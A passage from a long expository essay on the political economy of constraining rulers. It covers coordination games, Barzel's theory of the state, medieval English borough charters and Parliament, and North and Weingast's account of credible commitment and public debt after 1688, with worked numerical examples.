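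In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each player with a small group that decided together, and found the same rates of robbery and resistance. But players risked only a little money, while people who resist a real ruler risk prison, so they may be harder to rally. The experiments also gave players no written rule, so they didn't test Weingast's claim that a constitution makes joint resistance easier.

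### Who draws the line, and for whom

People can coordinate around an unjust rule as easily as a just one. Suppose landowners and merchants write a charter that calls on everyone to resist if the king seizes land or goods, but doesn't mention forced labour. The king will avoid seizing land and goods, but he can still force labourers to work on his roads. Anyone who wants to resist on their behalf has no agreed signal to rally others.

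Even a fair rule needs somebody to interpret it, especially when a ruler claims that an emergency justifies his actions. In *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, Calvert and Johnson (1998) argued that subjects who read a clause differently may fail to act together. When merchants from five towns in and around Flanders agreed in 1261 to boycott dishonest English wool sellers, they appointed a man in each town to judge complaints. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, developed this view of law as a way to coordinate punishment. On this view, rules should be clear, stable and general, and their interpreters should be neutral. A ruler who appoints the judges can change what counts as a violation without amending the constitution.

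Constitutions are supposed to help subjects coordinate against a ruler who breaks the rules, but many don't last long. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within 16 years. This estimate doesn't show how many failed because subjects couldn't coordinate.

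Groups also differ in how much they have to fear. In Weingast's game, the favoured group defends the victim because it would otherwise lose 6 a year. Now suppose it would lose L a year, and that the ruler offers it a bribe of b. It resists only if:

δ ≥ (1 + b)/(1 + b + L)

With a bribe of 1, the threshold is 0.25 when L is 6 and 0.67 when L is 1. If L is zero, no amount of patience is enough. A group that the ruler can't do without, or that has its own soldiers, therefore has the least reason to defend others, although its help would often be the most valuable.

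### Censorship and surveillance

A ruler can prevent joint resistance without persuading anyone that he is right. Suppose he has robbed both groups, and any group that resists alone now ends up with −20 instead of 1, because he jails its members. If p is the chance that the other group joins in, resisting is worthwhile only if:

7p − 20(1 − p) ≥ 2

This requires p to be at least 0.81. Suppose the groups plan to rise on a certain day, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of hearing about it. A group that hears can be confident enough to rise, because the other has probably heard too. If censorship cuts the chance to 70 percent, neither group rises, even when both have heard. Harsh punishment makes censorship much more effective, because with the original payoff of 1, p needed to be only 0.17, and the censor would have had to block five messages in six.

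Cason and Mui pointed out that rulers also gain from watching what subjects tell each other. Their example was a 2012 Chinese rule requiring microblog users to register under their real names. By their reasoning, even nonpolitical clubs and religious meetings can threaten a ruler, because people who attend learn whom they can trust.

Surveillance lets a ruler with little force deter a large crowd. Suppose 1,000 people want to protest, and each will do so unless his chance of going to jail is above 50 percent. The ruler has only 100 cells. If he arrests people at random, each protester faces a 10 percent chance of jail, and they all protest. Instead, he divides them into ten groups of 100 and announces that he will arrest journalists first, then lawyers, then students, and so on. The journalists would certainly go to jail, so they stay at home. The lawyers would then be arrested first, so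 they stay at home too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining group, so nobody protests.

Basu (2021) used his Incarceration Game in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* to examine how leadership can go wrong, and argued for conventions set in advance that limit a leader's power. Without such limits, subjects may still be safer if the ruler can't tell them apart. In one version of their experiment, Cason and Mui shuffled the subjects' labels every round, so the ruler no longer knew which of them had defied him. Favoured subjects then resisted 30 percent of the time, up from 13 percent, and successful joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 percent.

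## Why a ruler might accept checks on himself

A ruler who keeps his subjects divided is harder to overthrow, but he may also be poorer. The economist Yoram Barzel argued that some rulers would therefore do better to let their subjects organise, even though the subjects could then act together against their ruler. In *Property rights and the evolution of the state* (2000), Barzel assumed that both despots and subjects want as much wealth as they can get, and asked when this would lead a despot to accept the rule of law.

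### What a right is worth

Barzel distinguishes economic rights from legal rights. A person's economic right to something is what he can expect to enjoy from it, by using it or trading it. His legal right is what the state will enforce. Suppose a farmer holds the deed to a field that yields 100 a year, but soldiers take the whole crop two years in five. His legal right covers all 100, while his economic right is worth 60. A slave may have no legal right to anything, but if his master usually lets him keep what he earns on Sundays, he has an economic right to most of it.

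In a review of Barzel's later book for the Independent Institute, the political scientist Georg Vanberg explains that Barzel expects even a well-behaved state to leave gaps in legal rights, because defining a right clearly enough to enforce it is costly. The state is less likely to protect unusual assets, and it may ban trade in goods that cause too many disputes.

A despot can easily write any legal right into a charter, but his subjects decide how hard to work based on their economic rights, so the charter raises output only if it changes what they expect to keep.

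### Replacing the overseer with a quota

Suppose a ruler has an estate worked by people who cannot leave. He pays an overseer 15 per worker to make each of them produce 60. Each worker needs 30 to live on, which leaves the ruler 15. One worker in four could produce 80 by working harder, and would willingly do so for anything over 10. The ruler can't tell which workers these are, and they have good reason to hide it, because if he knew, he would set them a bigger task and keep the difference.

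Now suppose he dismisses the overseer and demands a fixed quota of 25 a year from each worker. The worker keeps the rest, which makes him what economists call the residual claimant.

| | Ordinary worker, supervised | Able worker, supervised | Ordinary worker, quota | Able worker, quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Cost of overseer | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler receives | 15 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
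| Worker keeps | 30 | 30 | 35 | 55 |

The ruler gains 10 per worker without finding out which workers are able. He could try a quota of 40, the most an able worker would accept, but the other three-quarters of the workers could not pay it and would have to go back under an overseer. His average income per worker would then be about 21.

But the quota has to stay fixed. If the ruler raises it for anyone whose barn looks full, able workers will go back to producing 60. Although he no longer has to pay an overseer, he still has to convince his workers that he won't raise the quota.

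### Wealth against security

An able worker who keeps 55 can afford a horse and a sword, which he could not buy when he kept 30. Barzel's theory centres on the resulting trade-off between a despot's wealth and his safety at home. To produce more and so make him richer, subjects need rights, such as the right to own property, move about or vote, but those rights also make it easier for them to organise a revolt. The extra wealth is especially valuable to a despot who faces an outside threat, because it pays for his defence.

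Suppose, with invented numbers, that tight control brings the ruler 40 a year and carries a 2 percent yearly risk of revolt. Freeing his subjects raises his income to 60 and the risk to 10 percent. A hostile neighbour, if there is one, has a 20 percent chance each year of conquering him if he is poor and a 5 percent chance if he is rich. As in the earlier example of seizure and restraint, his discount factor is 0.95 and he gets nothing once he loses power.

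| The ruler's situation | Value of tight control | Value of freeing subjects | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile neighbour | 580 | 414 | keeps control |
| Hostile neighbour | 157 | 320 | frees them |
| Hostile neighbour, and freed subjects revolt with a chance of 40% | 157 | 131 | keeps control |

Outside threats make a despot more likely to grant rights, while insecurity at home makes him less likely to. War can also discourage him from granting them, because a king who needs money this month may seize it, as North and Weingast expected. A ruler who fears an invasion in ten years has time to profit from freer subjects, but one who is about to be invaded does not. The theory would be easier to test if historians could tell how much warning each ruler thought he had.

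### Despots who share power and people who hire a protector

The despot in Barzel's 2000 article gives up some of his power to make his promises believable. He helps his subjects build a collective-action mechanism, for example by letting a town choose its own officers and keep its own treasury and militia. The town is then harder to rob, so its people can believe that he won't rob it.

Barzel's book *A Theory of the State* starts with people who have no ruler. They need someone to enforce deals that last for years or involve strangers, but they foresee that he could make himself dictator, so they agree to pool their strength against him before they give him power. *Collective Action and Collective Decisions* (Barzel 2001) explains that they must organise first because otherwise the strongest person among them can subdue the rest one at a time.

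This resembles Buchanan's contract, except that in Barzel's account people arrange their defence against the enforcer first. They must be able to punish members who defect, and must require more than a simple majority for their decisions. *Tying the Protector's Hands* (Barzel 2001) adds that mobilizing everyone against the enforcer takes a lot of resources, so people will also try to make it unnecessary by keeping control of his budget, deciding what taxes to impose and how to spend the revenue.

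The book's argument implies that states should usually begin under the rule of law and that dictatorships should be rare. Vanberg objected that history looks more like the reverse. Barzel's defence was that the rule of law is easy to lose and hard to restore. Vanberg asked why people who could foresee the danger from a protector would fail to foresee that their safeguard was weak. Barzel's defence also implies that the world started with mostly lawful states and drifted towards dictatorship, which does not match the record either.

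The 2000 article avoids this objection because it begins with a despot already in power. It is also more useful for explaining restraint in existing rulers, because few of them were invited to rule.

### Parliament as a joint venture

A quota protects subjects only from the demands it covers, so a king who can add a war tax whenever he likes can still take everything they have left. Barzel (1997), in *Parliament as a wealth-maximizing institution*, used the connection between "the right to the residual and the right to vote" to explain why English kings came to share power with a parliament. Kings had trouble getting their subjects to cooperate because they could not commit to letting them keep the gains. Barzel argued that as the gains from cooperation grew and kings became more secure, they deliberately gave up some power so that their subjects could trust their promises.

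Suppose a fleet to clear pirates from the coast would cost 60. It would bring the king 40 a year in extra customs and save merchants 50, so neither side would pay for it alone. If the merchants contribute 35 and the king 25, each side gains 15. But once the king has the 35, he could keep it, which would leave him 20 better off this year than building the fleet. The merchants foresee this and pay nothing.

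Now suppose the merchants vote on the tax each year in a parliament, and refuse to grant another if the king misspends the money. If he cheats, he gains 20 once and loses 15 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later losses equal a loss of 135 today, so he builds the fleet. The vote also lets the merchants turn down a war that would be worth 30 to him and cost them 60. In this sense, parliament increases the joint wealth of the king and the people who vote in it.

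That joint wealth does not include everyone's wealth. England's property holders could help choose members of Parliament, but serfs could not, and a project might enrich the king and the voters at the serfs' expense.

Barzel and Kiser (1997), in *The Development and Decline of Medieval Voting Institutions*, applied the theory to England and France. Both countries developed assemblies that voted on taxes, but the French Estates General declined while the English Parliament survived. Barzel and Kiser gave two reasons for the difference. French voters' interests grew further apart, which made it harder to find projects that they would all pay for. For example, a town far from the sea has little use for a fleet. French kings were also less secure, so they had less to gain from cooperation whose benefits would come later.

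Barzel and Kiser's *Taxation and Voting Rights in Medieval England and France* (2002) divides taxes into customary, consensual and arbitrary ones. If voting existed to make joint projects possible, it should accompany some of these taxes and not others. England broadly fits this prediction, since the Crown collected its ordinary yearly revenue by custom but increasingly sought consent in Parliament for the extra taxes that paid for wars.

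Comparing England and France can't settle the question, though, because they differed in so many ways. The historian Gerald Harriss found that their kings made similar demands at the start of the Hundred Years' War, with very different results. Since Parliament could not refuse to pay for the common defence, the Commons tried to limit taxes to periods of open war and to control how the Crown spent the money. In France, taxation strengthened local autonomy and later the absolute monarchy. This account relies more on the common obligation to pay than on the king's security.

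Gabriel Leon argues that insecurity has the opposite effect. In his account, English kings faced so many revolts by their barons that they needed help from ordinary people and had to reward them with rights. Both arguments may be right about different groups. A king who fears an organised group has reason to keep it weak, and may strengthen its rivals to do so.

### Towns that bought out the sheriff

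Medieval English towns offer a better test, because hundreds of them were under the same Crown and only some gained the right to govern themselves. *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments* (Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer, 2022) traces 554 boroughs, meaning towns with a market and a trading community, from the Norman Conquest of 1066 onwards.

At first the king left tax collection to sheriffs. A sheriff bid for the right to collect a county's revenue, paid the king the agreed sum and kept anything above it. He typically held the office for only three to five years and often knew little about trade, so he had much in common with Olson's roving bandit. In the twelfth century, some towns began to buy out the sheriff through a Farm Grant, which let them appoint their own tax collectors and judges in return for a fixed yearly payment to the king, called the farm. The townspeople, instead of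 the sheriff, then kept any revenue above that payment.

The charter that King John gave Andover in 1205 is a rare record of what subjects would pay for a firmer promise. The town's farm, its fixed yearly payment, had been £80. The burgesses, its privileged townsmen, had paid an extra £15 a year to run the town for as long as the king pleased, and then added £10 more to hold that right permanently. The king could still take the town back if it failed to pay. But he received nearly a third more than before, and Andover no longer had to deal with a sheriff who profited from every extra penny he collected.

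Lords who could watch their towns closely were much less willing to make such a bargain. By 1348, 74 of the 145 royal boroughs had a Farm Grant, compared with only 16 of the 409 that belonged to other lords. Many of those lords lived in or near their boroughs and knew what went on there. Earls and archbishops, who held more land than other lords, gave grants more often, but only about a fifth as often as the king. In *Trade, Law and Order, and Political Liberties*, Meraglia similarly found that rulers who had more trouble controlling their officials were more willing to hand over the administration. This is what the quota argument predicts, because a ruler who can easily see what people produce gains less by letting them keep what is left over.

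The towns with grants were also more likely to get their own seats in Parliament. Angelucci and colleagues report that the king had summoned 71 percent of them by 1348, compared with 14 percent of other towns. Of the 64 towns that had both a grant and a seat, 58 got the grant first. *The economic origins of self-governance* (2022), an American Economic Association article, puts the difference in representation between otherwise similar towns with and without grants at about 40 percentage points.

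Kings did not hand out grants at random, and a town might have gained both a grant and a seat because it was rich. To check this, Angelucci and colleagues looked at towns well placed for trade, on a navigable river, the coast or a Roman road. Among royal boroughs, these towns were more likely to get both grants and seats. Among other lords' boroughs, where grants were rare, they had more trade and more people but not more seats. The pattern also held when the poorer half of the royal boroughs was compared with the richer half of the others. Wealth alone probably doesn't explain the link between grants and seats, though something else about royal towns could.

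The study supports Barzel's account of why a king would sell self-government, but gives less support to the idea that he created Parliament to constrain himself. Angelucci and colleagues think the king summoned these towns because sheriffs could no longer assess and collect taxes there, so he needed the towns' cooperation. The towns don't seem to have asked for seats or valued them highly. If having a vote made a king's promises believable, the towns should have been eager to get one, just as Andover was willing to pay for its grant.

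Kings also tended to issue Farm Grants during foreign wars. This fits Barzel's claim that outside threats lead rulers to grant rights. But kings at war also needed cash, and towns often paid a lump sum for their grants, so a king who thought only about funding that year's army would have sold them too.

### Kings who could compel attendance

Boucoyannis has argued that the English Parliament grew out of the Crown's strength. In *Kings as Judges* (2021), she extends this argument to 13 cases, including Castile, Hungary, Poland and Holland, with Russia and the Ottoman Empire for contrast.

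Attending an early Parliament was more like jury duty than a privilege. A great lord who stayed away without the king's written permission could face a penalty. Towns and counties had to pay their representatives' expenses, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. Boucoyannis points out that communities would normally prefer to avoid these costs and ignore the assembly's decisions, so a king needed considerable power to make the system work.

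Boucoyannis also questions whether taxation could have made Parliament a regular institution. In *Medieval Institutions*, an essay about the book, she reports that at most a third of meetings before 1350 dealt with taxes. In the two decades before 1295, when Edward I called the assembly later known as the Model Parliament, only 15 percent did. Kings needed extra taxes mainly in wartime, but people always had disputes to settle and grievances to raise. Parliament was also a court, and because the king could make the nobles attend it, he had a regular meeting where he could ask for money.

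This is awkward for Barzel's theory that kings and subjects met to finance joint projects. He could reply that a good court is a joint project, since it makes property safer and trade easier. But that reply makes his theory harder to test, because almost anything useful that a parliament did would then count as evidence for it.

Boucoyannis has substantial evidence that English kings were strong. Before Parliament emerged, they raised two to three times as much revenue as French kings, and before 1400 England could raise three times as many troops per head as France. In her dataset of 317 English nobles who lived between 1200 and 1350, the Crown had confiscated land from at least 44 percent for breaking their feudal obligations. According to the University of Oxford's *Power over the most Powerful*, before 1350 French kings sought consent more often than English kings did, if one counts regional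 meetings and those with only nobles or only towns. But French kings lacked the power to bring everyone into one assembly and bind them to its decisions.

For most of the other cases, she relies on historians' judgements of how much control the king had over land and nobles, because comparable figures seldom exist. Her argument also does better at explaining how a parliament could begin than why it would restrain a king. A king who can confiscate nearly half the nobility's estates may use an assembly to collect more taxes. In her account, the nobles learned only later to use it to limit them.

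Barzel and Boucoyannis both expect lasting parliaments under secure kings, but Barzel thinks these kings gave up power to make themselves trustworthy, while Boucoyannis thinks they used their power to make people attend. The English towns offer some support for both views. They paid for the right to govern themselves, which a king could profitably sell, but he had to order them to come to Parliament. The evidence that kings accepted checks on purpose is therefore stronger for town charters than for Parliament.

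### How the subjects get organised

Barzel's theory seems to assume what it sets out to explain. Subjects need an organisation to act together against a ruler, but they can create one only if they can already act together, in which case they hardly need it. Vanberg found no answer in *A Theory of the State*, where Barzel wrote of these organisations, "I simply assume that such arrangements exist".

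Olson and Buchanan thought a small group might manage to act collectively, and Barzel considers how a state and its collective-action mechanism could expand together. It is difficult for the group to stay together as it grows, and to grow before a larger band of robbers arrives.

A ruler who is already in place can help get dispersed people to act together. *Kings as Judges* criticises rival theories for failing to explain how they came to do so, and in Boucoyannis's account the king orders them to. Ertürk shows why a ruler's threats can make so much difference. In his model, all the lords would be better off if they stopped fighting one another for advantage, but each would do better still if he alone kept fighting.

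Suppose ten lords have a pact. If n of the others keep it, a lord gets 4n by keeping it and 20 + 2n by breaking it. Even if all nine others keep it, he gets 36 by keeping it and 38 by breaking it, so the pact fails. If the king fines cheats 8, a lord does better by keeping the pact whenever he expects at least seven others to do so. With a fine of 14, he needs to expect only four others to keep it.

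A king may well punish people for failing to pay a tax or attend a court, and people who meet regularly for his purposes can also use the meetings for their own. A town council that collects the king's revenue has a treasury, a list of householders, and officers whom people are used to obeying. This avoids the circularity, because the subjects don't have to create their first organisation in opposition to the ruler. It requires a ruler who has some use for organised subjects.

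Later English monarchs understood the danger, and from the sixteenth century they tried to put friendly groups in charge of towns and to influence town elections. Angelucci and colleagues class 66 of the 157 boroughs incorporated by charter between 1345 and 1641 as under strong royal influence, because the Crown chose the first members of the governing body and those members chose their successors. Towns with medieval Farm Grants kept their independence better. When civil war broke out in 1642, they were also more likely to raise volunteers to fight for Parliament against the king. The kings who sold the grants had been dead for centuries by then, so this risk can hardly have affected the price.

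## Making a ruler's promises believable

Charles I, the king those towns fought in 1642, found it hard to borrow because he and his father had treated their lenders so badly. With better credit, he could have raised a larger army. North and Weingast asked why English kings kept ruining their own credit, and what changed after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II. Their argument goes like this:

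1. A ruler gains when lenders trust him, because he can borrow more and pay less for it.
2. He loses that trust if he defaults. In most years, this is reason enough to pay.
3. In a war that threatens his throne, he needs money now and may not be around to use his credit later, so he defaults.
4. Lenders foresee this and hold back, so he can't borrow when he most needs to.
5. He would therefore do better under rules that he could not change alone, as long as he still had reason to obey them during the war.

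Suppose a king owes £100, and good credit is worth £6 a year to him from next year on. At a discount factor of 0.95, those future gains are worth £114 today, so he repays. Then a war gives him a one-in-five chance of losing his throne. His credit is now worth only £91 to him, so he defaults. Nobody who foresees this will lend to him during such a war at any interest rate. If he could not default, lenders would face only the risk that he loses the war, and some would lend at a high enough rate.

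North and Weingast saw such rules as a supplement to reputation, for times when reputation fails. Reputation can also fail when a ruler has another source of money. Edward I ruined the Jewish moneylenders, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars, an order of knights, in similar circumstances. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1989 that a government that defaults on foreign lenders may not need new ones if it can use the money it saves to buy insurance against bad years.

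### The Stuart kings and their lenders

The Stuarts, who came to the English throne in 1603, usually spent more than they received. They sold Crown lands to cover the gap, which left them with less income the next year. Parliament would grant new taxes only if the kings accepted limits on their power, and they refused. North and Weingast point out that the lack of a grant made Parliament's problem worse, because the king then looked harder for money he could take without Parliament's consent.

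One method was the forced loan, which the Crown obtained from wealthy subjects under threat. In 1626 it sent some of the leading refusers to prison and pressed others for military service abroad. It seldom repaid on time:

| Year of loan | Amount | Interest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1604–05 | £112,000 | 10% | £20,000 still unpaid at the end of 1609 |
| 1611–12 | £116,000 | 10% | £112,000 still unpaid in July 1616 |
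| 1617 | £96,000 | 10%, which the Crown cut to 8% in 1624 | unpaid until 1628 |
| 1625 | £60,000 | 8% | unpaid until 1628 |

The 1617 loan was due after one year. James I paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan. Over the next several years he paid no interest either, and the lenders had to agree to each renewal.

The Crown broke other promises. James sold the new title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number, but he then sold so many that the price had fallen to £220 by 1622. In 1640 Charles seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

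The courts offered little protection. The Star Chamber, a royal court that combined legislative, executive and judicial powers, could reverse ordinary judges' rulings against the king. The king could also replace the judges. James dismissed Chief Justice Coke for ruling against the Crown, and about a decade later Charles dismissed Chief Justice Crew.

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and Charles I was executed in 1649. But the old problem returned with the monarchy in 1660. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt, in what became known as the Stop of the Exchequer (the royal treasury). He gave his lenders long-term debt in exchange for their short-term notes, and the Crown still owed them much of the interest in 1688.

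In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) notes that the Stop spared loans that Parliament had authorised. This fits North and Weingast's argument well, because the king repudiated only the promises he had made alone. But Cox also sees the Stop as part of a plan to escape Parliament's control of royal finances, so a shortage of money may not fully explain the Stop.

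### What the settlement changed

After 1688, Parliament used a mixture of laws and new habits to close off the ways in which kings had broken their promises:

- Only Parliament could grant new taxes, and the king had too little income of his own to govern without it.
- Parliament audited how the government had spent its money.
- The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. They kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament voted to remove them.
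- The king lost most of his power to make rules by proclamation, and he had no special courts to enforce them.
- When the government took out a long-term loan, Parliament set aside a particular new tax to pay the interest. In 1698 it added a reserve fund in case these taxes brought in too little.

The Bank of England protected lenders in another way. In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to a large loan to incorporate as a bank, which then managed the government's loan accounts. Government revenue increasingly passed through the Bank, so if the government stopped paying its lenders, the Bank could withhold the money. Like a merchant guild, the Bank allowed many lenders together to cut off funds to a king who could easily have done without any one of them.

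The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue* uses the baronets to argue that a rule against changing promises is not enough without control over new ones, because a ruler could make existing promises worthless by selling more of the same kind. Cox adds that a king who could borrow without Parliament's consent could spend the money and then make Parliament choose between a new tax and a default.

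These arrangements help when reputation is weak because they reduce what the king can gain by cheating. In the earlier example of seizure and restraint, the ruler held back only if his discount factor was at least 0.74. If judges, auditors and the Bank cut what he can seize from 100 to 50, a discount factor of 0.44 is enough. He may then keep his word even when a war makes him care much less about the future.

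But few of the rules were new. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, point out that Parliament had set up financial oversight in 1624, 1644 and 1667, and that a law of 1641 had banned courts like the Star Chamber. Earlier kings had got around such rules, so the argument depends on why William and his successors would obey them.

### Why the king would obey

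North and Weingast gave two reasons why a king would keep to the settlement. First, Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who broke it. Parliament had removed two kings in forty years, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 helped define what would lead it to remove another. Second, Parliament agreed to give the Crown enough money. A king with adequate taxes had less reason to seize his subjects' wealth. William also wanted to fight a major war against France, and he could do so by working with Parliament, which made the new division of power worth keeping.

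The threat of removal is the weaker of the two. As Pincus and Robinson observe, James II already knew what could happen to kings, since his father had been beheaded. The threat still did not restrain him. Cox considers removal too dangerous and clumsy a punishment for misspending, and thinks it had little influence on how kings behaved after 1688.

If Parliament grants a king plenty of money for life, he has less reason to steal, but he also has less reason to listen to Parliament. Parliament avoided this by keeping its grants short. English kings since Henry IV had received the customs duties for life, and William wanted the same. Parliament gave them to him for six months, then another six months, then a year, then four years. Some of James II's duties had also had time limits, but several ran for eight years. Losing revenue that far in the future is a weaker threat, because at a discount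 rate of 10 percent, losing £100 in eight years is equivalent to losing £47 today, while losing it in six months is equivalent to losing £95.

Even a short grant is hard to withhold while an army is in the field, because Parliament might lose the war. Cox thinks Parliament found a less damaging punishment in ministerial responsibility. The king had to act on the advice of ministers, and Parliament could threaten to withhold money until he dismissed a minister whose advice it disliked. It seldom had to carry out the threat, because the king could replace a minister much more easily than the money.

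This became central to a rival account of the whole settlement. *War, Moral Hazard, and Ministerial Responsibility* (Cox 2011) argues that royal defaults were a symptom of moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when other people will bear much of the burden. On this view, having someone answer to Parliament for a war mattered more than being able to trust the king to repay a war loan.

### Why Parliament did not take the king's place

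A Parliament strong enough to restrain a king might also be able to rob people itself. North and Weingast grant that its motives "were no more lofty than those of the Crown", but they think several things restrained it.

Parliament still needed the king, because it could fund only what the Crown had proposed. A group that wanted a favour at public expense had to win over both, and the favour also had to survive in the courts. Members of Parliament had varied interests, so a favour cost more to buy from them than from one king. Parliament had destroyed the royal machinery for regulating trade in 1641, and many people would have opposed rebuilding it, since nobody could be sure who would control it later. The Whigs, the party with the closest ties to commerce, drew support from people who wanted the government to leave their business and the courts alone.

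These are good reasons to expect less arbitrary seizure, but Parliament still intervened in the economy. Pincus and Robinson show that it passed far more laws than before, including one in 1701 to protect English textile makers from foreign cloth. It also made farmland easier to enclose, and poorer villagers often lost their use of common land as a result. The settlement gave a veto to the property owners whom Parliament represented, not to everyone a law might harm.

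The balance was also temporary. North and Weingast acknowledge that its designers worried much more about the king than about Parliament. The checks on Parliament weakened as the Crown lost power in the later eighteenth century.

### Whose veto it is

North and Weingast concluded from England's example that a government's promises should be easier to believe when there are more veto players, the people or bodies that must consent before a policy can change. With more veto players, more groups can block an attack on their interests.

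Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, agrees that having several veto players makes a ruler's promises more believable on average, but argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Lenders wanted the government to pay its debts. Landowners paid much of the tax that serviced those debts, so they could gain from a default, at least in the short run. Most members of Parliament were landowners, and only about one in seven members of the Commons was a "monied man". A single assembly full of lenders would have protected lenders, but three bodies full of landowners might not have.

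A veto is also less useful when money runs short. If the government has enough revenue to pay, it needs a new law to stop paying, and any veto player can block that law. If revenue falls, it needs a new tax to go on paying, and any veto player can block the tax. Suppose each body has a 60 percent chance of siding with lenders, independently of the others. The chance of default is then:

| Bodies that must consent | Default when revenue is sufficient | Default when paying requires a new tax |
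|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 6% | 78% |

The Bank of England changes the second case because it can hold on to government revenue if the bodies can't agree on a tax, so a deadlock no longer hurts only the lenders. The government could abolish the Bank's privileges, but only with everyone's consent. Stasavage concludes that lenders are safe if they control every veto, or if they control just one and have an institution like the Bank. Lenders too few to control a veto themselves can still be safe if they belong to a reliable coalition that does.

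He thinks such a coalition, the Whig party, protected English lenders. Suppose an assembly has 15 financiers, 40 Whig landowners and 45 Tory landowners. Paying the debt costs each landowner 4, so if the assembly voted only on the debt, the financiers would lose by 85 votes to 15. But each Whig landowner would gain 10 from a law to keep Catholics off the throne, which the Tories oppose. If the financiers vote for that law and the Whig landowners vote to pay the debt, both measures pass by 55 to 45, and each Whig landowner gains 6 overall.

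Once the law had passed, though, a Whig landowner could gain another 4 by voting to default, so the party needed a way to hold its members to the bargain. Whig leaders could influence who stood for election, and Whig clubs expelled members who defied the party. The party seems to have held together. Between 1708 and 1710, a Whig majority in the Commons raised the tax on land, even though most of its members owned land.

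Financiers may have bribed the landowners. Stasavage accepts that money changed hands, but argues that financiers who relied on bribes would have paid both parties. Instead, they mostly sided with the Whigs, who outnumbered Tories among the Bank's directors by 30 to 3. Either way, lenders had something to offer, whereas a labourer without a vote or money could not have joined such a bargain, however many bodies had a veto.

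The Tories won the Commons in 1710, which provides a partial test because the people in charge changed but the constitution didn't. The government's borrowing costs rose, and in 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company, offering the holders no other way to get their money back. This supports Stasavage's claim that several vetoes are not enough to protect lenders. It fits his own conditions less well, since the Whigs seem to have kept their majority in the Lords until Queen Anne created twelve Tory peers in 1712. By his account, that majority and the Bank should have protected lenders. Perhaps they didn't because the government was already struggling to pay, and a veto could not have produced the money. The new peers also show that a ruler who can choose a body's members can take away its veto without changing any rule.

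Stasavage's French cases are more speculative. When Louis XIV died in 1715 and left the government deep in debt, some ministers wanted to summon the Estates General for the first time in a century. One of them, the duc de Saint-Simon, favoured this because he expected the assembly to default on the debt. Most of its members would be taxpayers from the provinces, while the king's lenders were financiers in Paris. Saint-Simon clearly didn't expect an assembly to make the Crown's promises safer, but nobody knows whether he was right, because the regent, who governed for the young Louis XV, never called it and defaulted anyway.

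In 1716 the regent let the Scottish financier John Law found a national bank, partly on the English model. Since the regent could close it at will, Law had to keep him happy, and the bank printed far too many notes and failed in 1720. In 1789 the new National Assembly considered creating another national bank but rejected the proposal. The assembly had few bankers and no party that could sustain a bargain, and opponents objected that the bank would mainly serve the "bankers and capitalists of Paris".

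## Did the settlement of 1688 bind the Crown?

If the settlement made the Crown's promises believable, people who had refused to trust the Stuarts with their money should have begun to lend it. North and Weingast looked for this change in the government's accounts:

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
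| 1700 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

Inflation can't account for the growth in government debt after 1688, since prices were slightly lower in 1750 than in 1688. In the first nine years, the debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national income to about 40 percent.

William III wanted to borrow heavily because of the war with France, but the war doesn't explain why people were willing to lend to him. If the only change had been that the government needed more money, lenders could have charged higher interest. Instead, the rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

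The fall in interest rates is less clear than it looks, because the loans also differed in other terms. In March 1694 the government borrowed £1 million at 14 percent and £1.2 million at 8 percent. Subscribers to the 8 percent loan also got to form the Bank of England, which presumably made up for some of the difference in interest. The series also begins in 1693, so it can't show what long-term lenders would have charged the Stuarts.

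### Cheap credit came late

In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) followed British borrowing from 1690 to 1790. They found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates. The English constitution can hardly have caused changes the two countries shared, so it explains only part of the fall in British rates to 3 percent. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

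They also found that Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European states that protected property less well. The historian Stephan Epstein, whom Cox quotes, gives an example that fits poorly with North and Weingast's argument. In the early 1690s England paid 10 percent on short-term loans, while Louis XIV's France, the model of an absolute monarchy, offered 5 percent on long-term ones. Epstein thought that England was simply late to adopt financial methods that its rivals already used.

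Cox agrees that England was late but blames politics. A king who controlled taxes could assure lenders that he would have the money to repay them. The Stuarts couldn't raise new taxes without Parliament, so nobody would lend to them for long. William knew how long-term public debt worked when he arrived from Holland, yet he refused to accept it on Parliament's terms until 1693, when he was desperate for war funds and some of his customs revenue was about to expire. If Cox is right, lenders cared about a king's ability to pay as well as his willingness, and an absolute king could be better able to pay.

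Cox also argues that interest rates are a poor measure of trust, because lenders who distrust a king mostly respond by lending him less. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that good credit is worth £91 to a king in wartime, so he will repay a debt of £90 but not one of £100. A lender can safely charge him £5 in interest on a loan of £85, but if the lender charges £15 to cover the risk, the king will default. A lender who distrusts him is therefore safer offering a smaller loan, or none.

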